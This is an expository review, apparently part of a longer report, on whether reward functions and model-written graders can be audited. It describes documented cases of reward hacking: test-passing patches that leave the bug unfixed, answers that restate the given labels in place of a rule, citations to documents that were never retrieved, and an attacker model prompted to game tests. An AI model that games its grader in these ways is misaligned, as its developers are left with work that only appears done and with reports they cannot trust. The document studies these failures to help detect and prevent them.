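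Raising the penalty creates a different problem. In the example above, requiring 100,000 kilometres between collisions would take a penalty of about 100,000 points per crash. An agent that is still learning crashes often, so it would score highest by staying still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it as the agent improves.

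This is the best evidence that experts can find serious flaws in reward functions by reading them and doing arithmetic, without training anything. It doesn't show how many flaws they missed or how much harm the flaws did. The researchers saw no catastrophic loopholes in the published driving results and suspect that the original designers had already removed them by trial and error.

Eureka's rewards would all trigger the trial-and-error warning, because Eureka searches for them by automated trial and error. Knox and colleagues worry that a reward tuned this way will suit only the conditions in which the designers tested it.

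### What the checks require

The checks require details beyond the reward function, such as the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. Most of the ten papers left out some of these details, and Knox and colleagues had to get them from the authors. A generated program would supply the exact reward function, but usually not those details.

Some checks are also impractical by hand in complex domains. A reader can score a parked car and a crash on paper, but for a robot hand turning a cube they would need the position of every joint at every step. Because the reward is a program, engineers can run it on recordings instead, as CARD does. They still have to decide which behaviours to compare, and agents often exploit a reward through behaviours nobody thought to include.

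A reward term can also be easy to read but hard to judge. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the size of a collision penalty means little by itself, because its effect depends on the other rewards and penalties. In their example, a car is stuck behind an obstacle. If it loses 1 point per second for standing still and 100 points for a collision, which also ends the drive, it does better by hitting the obstacle than by waiting more than 100 seconds. They also list nine papers whose rewards ignore passengers' comfort and call for a standard way to validate driving rewards.

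### Four numbers that experts got wrong

Driving rewards combine many terms, so their designers understandably missed some problems. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning a much simpler task, with a reward function of four numbers.

The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can't eat while thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for each combination of hunger and thirst. One of them chose these rewards:

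| Agent's condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1.0 |

Each number is a sensible rating of how good the condition is, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, which earns up to 0.3 per step. On the study's smaller grid, the food can be nine steps away. An agent that sets out for it has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the way (1 − 0.9⁹). If it arrives in time, it can eat for about ten steps on average, earning 1 point each. It then loses most of those points on the nine-step walk back, at −1 per step.

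Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward function that failed to represent the task. At least 11 of the 30 functions worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite corners, so a reader who checked only the easy layout would have approved them.

The most common cause was rating conditions one at a time, which 83% of participants described doing. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up. One participant correctly explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet submitted a function that gave 0.5 for that condition. The function failed in the opposite-corner layout for that reason.

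These results are discouraging for people who hope to check reward functions by reading them, because the participants knew what they wanted the agent to do, had only four numbers to check and could train agents to test them. However, 29 of the 30 participants were students, and the study asked them to write a reward function, not to look for faults in one. Booth and colleagues found the faults with software that calculated the best policy for each reward function. Such an exact calculation is easy on a small grid but usually impossible for a robot.

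### The same reward under different algorithms

The paper also shows the limits of reading a reward function on its own. The 92% figure for trial-and-error design comes from its survey of 24 practitioners, which Ma and colleagues cite for the finding that 89% considered their rewards suboptimal. Trial and error usually means testing rewards with one algorithm, so Booth and colleagues examined whether a reward that works with one algorithm also works with others.

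The researchers took 107 reward functions that participants had tried and that represented the task correctly in the easy layouts. They trained agents on each function with four algorithms and, for each algorithm, ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger. If a reward's quality depended only on the reward, the rankings would match. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the six pairs of algorithms scored between −0.08 and 0.25. In a larger experiment with 5,196 reward functions and a single algorithm, changing the discount factor or learning rate also changed the rankings almost completely.

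One reward function scored 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C, where the score is the number of steps without hunger over all of training. The researchers had picked out an extreme case, so these figures exaggerate the difference. When they trained 30 more agents with each algorithm, the averages were still far apart, at about 139,000 and 15,000. A low score here means the agent learned slowly or not at all, so it isn't evidence of gaming.

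The human participants had the same problem. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a function that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a function that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031. The researchers ran these tests with their own settings, so a submitted function may have worked better with the settings the participant chose.

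Someone who reads a reward program can judge whether it describes the task, but not whether an agent will learn from it. Eureka tests its candidate reward programs with a single learning algorithm and fixed settings, so the programs it selects may depend heavily on both.

### Choosing between rewards by reading them

Muslimani and colleagues came closest to testing reading on its own. They developed a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, that measures how far a reward function agrees with a person about which behaviour is better. The person ranks some examples of behaviour, and the reward function ranks the same examples by total reward. The score then compares the two rankings pair by pair:

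score = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means every pair is reversed.

In the driving example, a safe trip earned 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A risky driver who succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the reward function ranks risky driving above staying parked, while most people would prefer to stay parked. The other five pairs are in the right order, so the score is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67. If crashing earned less than −90, all six pairs would be in the right order.

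Calculating the score doesn't require a correct reward function for comparison, which designers rarely have. Rescaling the reward or adding potential-based shaping doesn't change the score, provided that the examples being compared start from the same conditions. But all pairs count equally, so ranking a crash above a parked car counts no more against the reward function than swapping two almost identical drives. The score also won't reveal a loophole unless one of the ranked examples uses it.

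Eleven practitioners tried the score on the same food-and-water task. They first learned the rules, played the game and watched recordings of 12 episodes that an "expert" had ranked. They then saw two reward functions at a time and chose the one they thought better matched the expert's preferences. The researchers determined the right choice by training agents on both functions.

| What participants could see, besides the ranked recordings | Better reward chosen |
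|---|---|
| The two reward functions | 65% |
| The same, plus their alignment scores | 93% |
| The same, plus scores and a chart comparing the rankings | 95% |

Muslimani and colleagues report a 41% improvement over the success rate without the score. Participants also found the work less demanding when they had the score.

The first row is the most relevant to readable rewards. With only the reward functions to go on, six of the eleven participants did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. At least three chose correctly every time, but one of them wrote that it is "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Taking longer didn't reliably help, since six participants spent more time without the score than with it and still did worse without it.

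The researchers chose pairs that were likely to mislead, including functions that rate conditions one at a time, so 65% may be low for an ordinary pair of four-number rewards. But generated programs are much longer, and nothing in the study suggests that people would find them easier.

The 93% is less impressive than it looks because the "expert" ranking came from the task metric, which the researchers also used to judge the trained agents. That metric was therefore close to an answer key. In practice, a person would have to rank the examples, which takes time and can introduce mistakes.

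### Tuning a reward for a lunar lander

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, a follow-up by Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), tested the score on a harder task, using a person's preferences. Eleven practitioners tuned the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. The reward is a sum of eight terms, and participants chose the weight of each.

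Everyone received pseudocode for the terms and 15 pairs of video clips, with the expert's preferred clip marked in each pair. They could also see the total reward that their current weights gave each clip. Six of the eleven participants also saw the alignment score.

Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the score and 20% of the time in the group without it. The difference was statistically significant, but it depends on very few people. In the group without the score, the reported spread implies that one participant's reward worked almost every time and the other four participants' rewards almost never worked.

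Those five people had much of the information they needed, since they could read the terms and check, pair by pair, whether the weights favoured the right clip. The score mainly added up those comparisons for them. So part of the difficulty of judging a reward may be keeping track of many small comparisons, which software does easily.

Even with the score, participants changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues considered this too much work, so they trained reward models to maximise a version of the score directly. People then don't have to tune the weights, but if the reward model is a neural network, they no longer have readable code.

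### A person who noticed a missing penalty

Few papers show a person reading a generated reward program and asking for a repair. Ma and colleagues recorded one example in an experiment where GPT-4 received typed comments on a running humanoid and wrote one program per round instead of 16.

The person's earlier comments described what the robot was doing, such as hopping on one foot. After the next revision, the person compared two versions of the code, told GPT-4 that it had removed a penalty for keeping the torso low, and asked it to put the penalty back. GPT-4 apologised and did so.

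The same revision had also removed a reward for keeping the torso high. The comment didn't mention the removal, and the final program doesn't restore the reward. Another mistake lasted through several versions. In a line commented as a penalty for jumping, GPT-4 checked whether positions 54 and 55 in the list of observations were zero, which it took as a sign that the robot had left the ground. According to the simulator code printed in the paper, however, those positions hold the forces at two of the robot's joints, and the force sensor readings start at position 75. The line therefore can't detect whether the feet are off the ground. The robot that hopped on one foot had trained with this line, and when the person complained about the hopping, GPT-4 added new terms but left the line in place. A reader has to count through the list of observations to find the mistake, and the comment gives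 no reason to do so.

The 20 students who later compared the gaits saw only videos of the robots, and they mostly preferred the slower, steadier gait. As with Text2Reward, where people gave feedback on videos without seeing the code, the result shows that written comments can improve behaviour. It doesn't show how much the one comment about the code contributed, because the students didn't see a robot trained without that repair.

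### Language models as reviewers

Language models can also review reward code, as the critic in ARM-FM does. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Auto MC-Reward*, measured what such a reviewer adds. Their system writes rewards for the video game Minecraft and uses GPT-4 in three roles:

1. The designer writes a reward function and explains its reasoning in comments.
2. The critic checks whether the code matches that reasoning, meets the requirements and takes the facts of the game into account. If it objects, the designer revises the code. This happens up to three times before training, and training then goes ahead even if the critic hasn't approved.
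3. The analyser looks at the last 32 steps of failed episodes after training and suggests improvements. It gets the agent's actions and rewards, but doesn't need the reward code.

In one task, the agent had to find diamonds underground without dying in lava:

| Roles in use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Designer only | 35.1% |
| Designer and critic | 40.5% |
| Designer and analyser | 43.1% |
| All three | 45.2% |

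The critic added 5.4 percentage points without the analyser and 2.1 with it. The paper's table gives no margins of error, and the 2.1-point gain could easily be due to chance.

In an example from Li and colleagues, a designer writing a penalty for touching lava might call it "magma" in the code, although the game uses "lava". The program would run without an error, but the penalty would never apply. A critic with the list of block names can catch this before training.

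The paper's two examples of gaming were found only after training. One reward function rewarded the agent for moving, so the agent went back and forth in the same place. The analyser detected this, and the designer changed the reward to favour places the agent hadn't visited. A later version penalised having lava in view. The agent learned to look up or down to avoid seeing the lava, which also stopped it from exploring properly. The designer then restricted the camera angle, and the agent learned to turn away from lava and keep searching.

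A careful reader might have predicted the back-and-forth movement, which is another case of a bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly. The trick with the camera is harder to predict. But this isn't a fair test of whether models can find loopholes by reading, because the critic's main job was to check that the code was correct and consistent, and because GPT-4 is much weaker than current models.

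The system's software converts the designer's output to 1, 0 or −1 for final outcomes such as success or death, and to 0.1, 0 or −0.1 for guidance along the way. Without a code review, this prevents a common flaw in which one guidance term dwarfs everything else in a single step. Small bonuses can still add up. At the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, a guidance bonus of 0.1 at every step is worth up to 10 points, ten times the reward for success.

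The ablation measures how well agents did after a review, not how many flaws the critic found. Researchers could measure flaw detection by planting known flaws in working programs, mixing them with sound ones, and counting the flaws a model catches and its false alarms.

### Code compared with an opaque reward

None of these studies tests whether people detect gaming better with generated reward code than with an opaque reward, such as a neural network, so the benefit of readability remains an inference from other results. Much of the evidence on human readers also comes from overlapping research teams, and two of the experiments use the same small grid.

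In a direct test, two groups would get the same videos of trained agents and the same record of rewards. One group would also get the reward program, and the other a neural network trained to produce the same rewards. Both groups would say whether each agent was gaming its reward and try to fix any problem they found. The researchers would then retrain the agent to see whether the fix worked. Some of the agents should be doing the task properly, so that a participant who suspects every reward doesn't get a perfect score. The programs and training logs that Wang and colleagues released could supply much of the material.

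## Audits of the code that rewards language models

Developers also use reward code to train language models. When a model learns to program or solve mathematics problems, its reward often comes from a *grader*, a program that checks each answer, for instance by running tests on the model's code. People can read a grader, just as they can read Eureka's reward programs. Many of these tasks also come with a correct solution, which researchers can compare with the answers the grader accepts. Audits can therefore count how often graders reward wrong answers, which the robotics studies don't do.

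Language models write some of these graders. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a model writes programs that check the state of a website after an agent uses it and return a reward of 1 or 0. *RLAR* (2026) describes an agent that writes Python scripts to check answers in mathematics and programming. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) has a model write a task, its solution and its tests together, and keeps the task only if the solution passes. This catches tests that reject the model's own solution, but not tests that also accept wrong solutions.

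People wrote most of the graders in the audits below, so the resulting rates are only indirect evidence about reward code written by language models.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examines 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. A model has to fix the reported problem by writing a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The projects' developers wrote the tests and the correct patches.

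Rajan had Claude models attack the tests. The attacker saw the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct patch, and proposed up to three patches meant to pass without solving the problem. Rajan ran these patches and compared each passing one with the correct patch, using a script written by another model that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable if any passing patch gave a different result from the correct one.

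| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Tasks where the difference appears on an input from the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the correct patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same each time, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The 32.0% rate is more relevant to training than the 57.8% rate because a model in training doesn't see the correct patch, although nobody tells it to cheat.

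The figures for hackable tasks also include patches that may be acceptable, since two good fixes can behave differently on an input that the bug report doesn't mention. Rajan read Sonnet 4's passing patches and found a clear hack in 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%). Many of these hacks handled only the cases in the tests. The sample is also narrow, because all 49 tasks came from two projects.

These rates show what the tests would allow. To find out what tests had actually rewarded, Rajan examined 5,016 recorded solutions that other researchers had used to train a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. Those researchers had kept only solutions that passed the tests, so the model was trained to imitate only passing solutions. The tasks were partly artificial, because bugs had been inserted into existing projects and a language model had written the bug reports.

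Rajan ran a sample of 873 solutions whose text differed from the correct fix:

| Result | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Behaved differently from the correct fix on some input | 530 (60.7%) |
| Behaved differently on an input described in the bug report | 169 (19.4%) |
| Wrong, according to a model that reviewed those 169 | 60 (6.9%) |

A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and judged another 32 cases wrong, which gives a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labelled any of them. The same method gave 5.4% in a second training set and 2.3% in a third.

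These are rates of rewarded wrong answers, only some of which were gaming. Some patches checked for the test's own inputs, while others were incomplete fixes that could have been honest mistakes. In 15 of the cases the reviewer called harmless, the rewarded patch followed the bug report more closely than the official fix did.

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher rate in an audit of 4,487 solutions that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. A model wrote new tests for each solution, and the audit kept only those that the task's correct solution passed. If a solution failed one, a second model checked whether the task really required the tested behaviour. By this measure, 34.4% of the solutions were wrong. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose tests were written by hand to avoid weak ones.

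Rajan also audited DeepSWE and found only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 that had passed, or 0.9%. The two audits covered different sets of solutions, but much of the gap probably comes from how they judged differences in behaviour. Running the code in Rajan's sample showed that 542 patches (40%) behaved differently from the correct solution on a stated requirement, close to Yao and colleagues' 43.5%. Two models then agreed that 47 of those were wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12.

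### Reading code and running it

Rajan's study also compares reading with execution. Before running the comparison scripts, Rajan read 20 passing patches and predicted which would behave like the correct patch, and all 20 predictions matched the results. This shows that a careful reader can do well when the patches are short and the correct version is beside them. But there was only one reader, and 18 of the 20 patches behaved differently from the correct one, so guessing "different" every time would have been right 18 times. Rajan was also reading the solutions and did not look for weaknesses in the tests.

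Language models did much worse when they tried to repair the tests. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote extra tests to block the hacks, and Rajan ran them on the correct patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. One imported code from the wrong place, and another checked for the opposite of a function's documented behaviour. Using such tests as a reward would penalise correct solutions.

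Rajan filtered out the tests that failed on the correct patch, then had a model read each remaining test and judge whether it would block the hack it was written for. Of the 42 "yes" verdicts that could be checked by execution, 16 (38%) were wrong. In an earlier run without the filter, the model classified 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

Two runs are enough to tell whether a test blocks a particular hack:

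| Result on the correct patch | Result on the hack | What the test does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Blocks the hack |
| Passes | Passes | Blocks nothing |
| Fails | Passes or fails | Rejects a correct solution |

A person or model who predicts these results by reading has to work out how the test will interact with the rest of the project, including code in other files and the software that runs the tests. Running the test in the real project makes this unnecessary. All 16 of the judge's errors belong in the second row.

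Execution also has limits. It covers only the inputs that someone chose to run, and the auditing software can contain mistakes. Rajan found that some of the repair runs had loaded the wrong file, so 19 of the 20 hacks those runs targeted differed from the ones that had passed the original tests. The method also needs a correct solution to compare against, which is rarely available for a robot's reward function, although recordings of successful and failed episodes can partly replace it, as in CARD.

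Models could repair many tests when their attempts were filtered by running them. Rajan eventually confirmed 324 wrong solutions in the SWE-agent-LM-32B data. For 290 of them, the system produced a new test that the correct solution passed and the wrong one failed.

Yao and colleagues' results suggest that a grader's weaknesses are hard to spot before anyone has tried to pass it. On three of their benchmarks, a model read each task, its tests and the correct solution, then wrote tests for anything that seemed missing. The new tests caught only 13.4% of the solutions the full audit had found to be wrong. When the model could also examine up to three submitted solutions per task and reuse the resulting tests on the others, the figure rose to 72.4%. About half of the solutions either method rejected had passed the full audit, so both methods may also reject correct solutions.

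### An audit of graders written by a model

The most direct evidence about model-written graders comes from Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*. They trained a small language model to give counterexamples to false mathematical statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate Python grader for each of 4,707 statements.

Zouak and colleagues planned to check the graders' code with hand-made tests but gave up. The graders used shortcuts that were incomplete in theory but worked on the cases that came up, so judging the code was slow and largely subjective. Instead, one author checked 177 of the graders' decisions on models' answers. Of the 101 accepted answers, 99 were valid counterexamples, a false-acceptance rate of 2.0%. Of the 76 rejected answers, 74 were invalid. The author found no sign of reward hacking.

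This is encouraging, but 101 accepted answers are too few to rule out a false-acceptance rate of several percent, and nobody else checked the labels. It also complicates the case for readable rewards, because the team could read its graders' code but found it more practical to check the graders' decisions.

The formula that turned the graders' output into a reward had a flaw that a reader could find with arithmetic. In one version, an example that met all the statement's conditions but failed to disprove it earned 0.35, while giving up earned −0.20. A second version gave a reward only when the example contradicted the statement's conclusion, whether or not it met the conditions, and scored any other readable answer the same as giving up. Models trained on the two versions were about equally good at disproving false statements. When shown true theorems, models trained on the first version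 recognised 33% as true, compared with 66% for models trained on the second. Every statement in training was false, so the models never saw a case where giving up was the right answer.

### Attacking a grader before training

Researchers can also look for loopholes by testing a grader on bad answers before using it to train a model. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, planted common programming mistakes in small graders and generated wrong answers to exploit them. The faulty mathematics grader accepted 83% of the wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 23%, and comparing numbers more strictly brought it to zero. A check for contradictory answers made no difference.

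Ray created both the mistakes and the wrong answers, so the 83% doesn't measure how reliable real graders are. The stepwise results are more useful because they show which fixes work. Ray also tested an existing open-source mathematics checker, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. A stricter checker accepted none, but it could interpret only 76% of all the answers, compared with 90% for the first. A stricter grader may therefore reject correct answers in an unfamiliar format.

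*HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) starts from recorded behaviour to audit a reward formula that researchers wrote for a language model. The model searches a collection of documents and answers questions with citations. The formula adds points for a correct answer and good evidence, and subtracts points for searches, invalid actions and signs of cheating.

The audit takes a transcript τ and makes an edit A that breaks a particular rule while keeping the question and answer the same. It then calculates the *paired margin*, the change in reward caused by the edit:

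M = R(A(τ)) − R(τ)

The attack counts as successful if the margin M is zero or more, meaning the reward formula scores the rule-breaking transcript at least as highly as the original. The rest of the transcript stays the same, so M measures only the effect of the edit.

Liu and colleagues tried three edits on transcripts for 593 questions. The formula always penalised two of them, deleting the searches and citing a nonexistent document. The third edit replaced a citation with one to a real document that the model had never retrieved. This attack succeeded for 4.3% of questions when a simple program chose the document without seeing the correct answer, and for 6.7% when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to eight candidates.

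The formula already penalised such citations, but too weakly. It averaged seven warning signs and multiplied the result by 0.55, so this sign lowered the score by only 0.55 ÷ 7, or about 0.08 points. Someone who saw the rule in the list could easily assume the formula enforced it.

A single check closed the loophole by subtracting 1.2 points from any answer that cited a real document missing from the search results. With this check, none of the attacks succeeded, so the success rate for attacks of this kind is likely below 0.5%. Checks against the other two edits added nothing.

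Liu and colleagues also tested a larger bundle of penalties that included the new check, and 3.4% of the attacks succeeded again. One of the extra penalties subtracts 0.8 points for citing a document that the dataset's annotators hadn't marked as evidence. Sometimes the original transcript already had this penalty and the attack removed it. Here is one of their examples:

| Reward formula | Paired margin |
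|---|---|
| Original | +0.81 |
| With the new check | 0.81 − 1.20 = −0.39 |
| With the full bundle | −0.39 + 0.80 = +0.41 |

Each penalty looks reasonable on its own, so a reader who checked them one at a time would probably miss the problem. The bundle was also stricter on average, so the problem doesn't show in the average margin either. An extra penalty can help an attack only if the original transcript breaks the extra rule and the attack fixes that violation.

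Liu and colleagues then trained one model with the original formula and another with the new check. The second model's citations were slightly more accurate, but the model didn't break the targeted rule any less often. The first model never broke it in 3,840 test transcripts, and the second broke it seven times, too few to show a real increase. During training, the new penalty applied to only 18 of 58,368 transcripts. The models hardly ever used the loophole, which fits Skalse and colleagues' point that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked.

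The training algorithm, GRPO, made the rare penalty even weaker. It compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer in a group gets the same penalty, the average falls by the same amount and the penalty has no effect. This happened in two of the seven groups that contained violations. With such a weak signal and only one training run per formula, the improvement in citations could easily be due to chance.

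### What happens when a model trains on a loose grader

In other experiments, models exploited loose graders heavily. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to find logical rules. In each task, the model saw descriptions of trains and had to give a rule that explained which ones were eastbound, such as having a red car.

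The loose grader checked only whether the answer gave the right direction for every train in the task, so a model could pass by restating the directions without finding a rule. The strict grader also renamed the trains and cars and checked the answer again. This second check rejects a list of named trains but still accepts a real rule.

For the copy trained with the loose grader, the scores from both graders rose together until about step 250. Then the loose grader's score kept rising while the strict grader's levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. An audit that stopped at step 200 would have missed this gap. For the copy trained with the strict grader, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run per grader, but the runs were otherwise identical, so this is good evidence that the loose grader caused the gaming.

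Helff and colleagues also tested released models for the same shortcut on 1,000 tasks. GPT-5 nano used it 368 times and GPT-5 four times. Olmo 3 32B never used it, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning, used it 13 times. Models that had apparently not been trained with automatic graders never used it. The pattern suggests that such training makes gaming more likely, though several models with this training never used the shortcut either.

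*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of grading errors lead to gaming. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Software could work out exactly which factors had determined each decision, so the researchers knew the true score of every explanation. They then weakened the grader in different ways, mostly by hand.

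Before training, they measured each grader's *selection error*, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. An error of 0.5 is no better than flipping a coin. The model's true score before this training was 0.73:

| Grader | Selection error | True score after training | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.87 | Learned to name the right factors |
| Ignores unnecessary factors | 0.208 | 0.65 | Named almost every factor |
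| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.71 | Learned almost nothing |
| Randomly misreads 15% of factors | 0.143 | 0.66 | Learned from noisy scores |
| Confuses similar factors | 0.030 | 0.83 | Little harm |

Only the second grader in this table led to gaming. In one of its two runs, the grader's score ended at 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The grader with random errors did about as much damage, but its own scores were also low, so a developer would have seen the problem. The grader that checked only the decision gave nearly every answer full marks, which left GRPO-style training with almost no differences in score to learn from.

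Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that developers should check both how often a grader scores the worse answer higher and whether it tends to score answers too highly overall. For the same selection error, graders that scored too highly did more damage. When the team repeated the experiment with different software and models, the grader that ignored unnecessary factors lowered the true score in all ten runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment. They tested several explanations for the smaller effect, and none accounted for it.

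A loose grader doesn't always do measurable harm. Rajan cites *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which studied naturally occurring gaps in the tests for short Python problems and found a difference of only 0.20 points on problems held out from training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, but it studies language models that judge answers against written criteria, and it doesn't examine which types of error cause harm.

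In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), by contrast, models trained on weak tests for LeetCode programming problems still hacked between 36% and 56% of the time late in training when the system ran a stronger check on randomly chosen passing answers and penalised the hacks it found. When the system instead started with problems that few answers had passed, hacking fell almost to zero within about ten training steps, with roughly half as many checks. GRPO gives a passing answer its largest boost when most other answers to the same problem fail, so hacks on these problems have the most influence on what the model learns.
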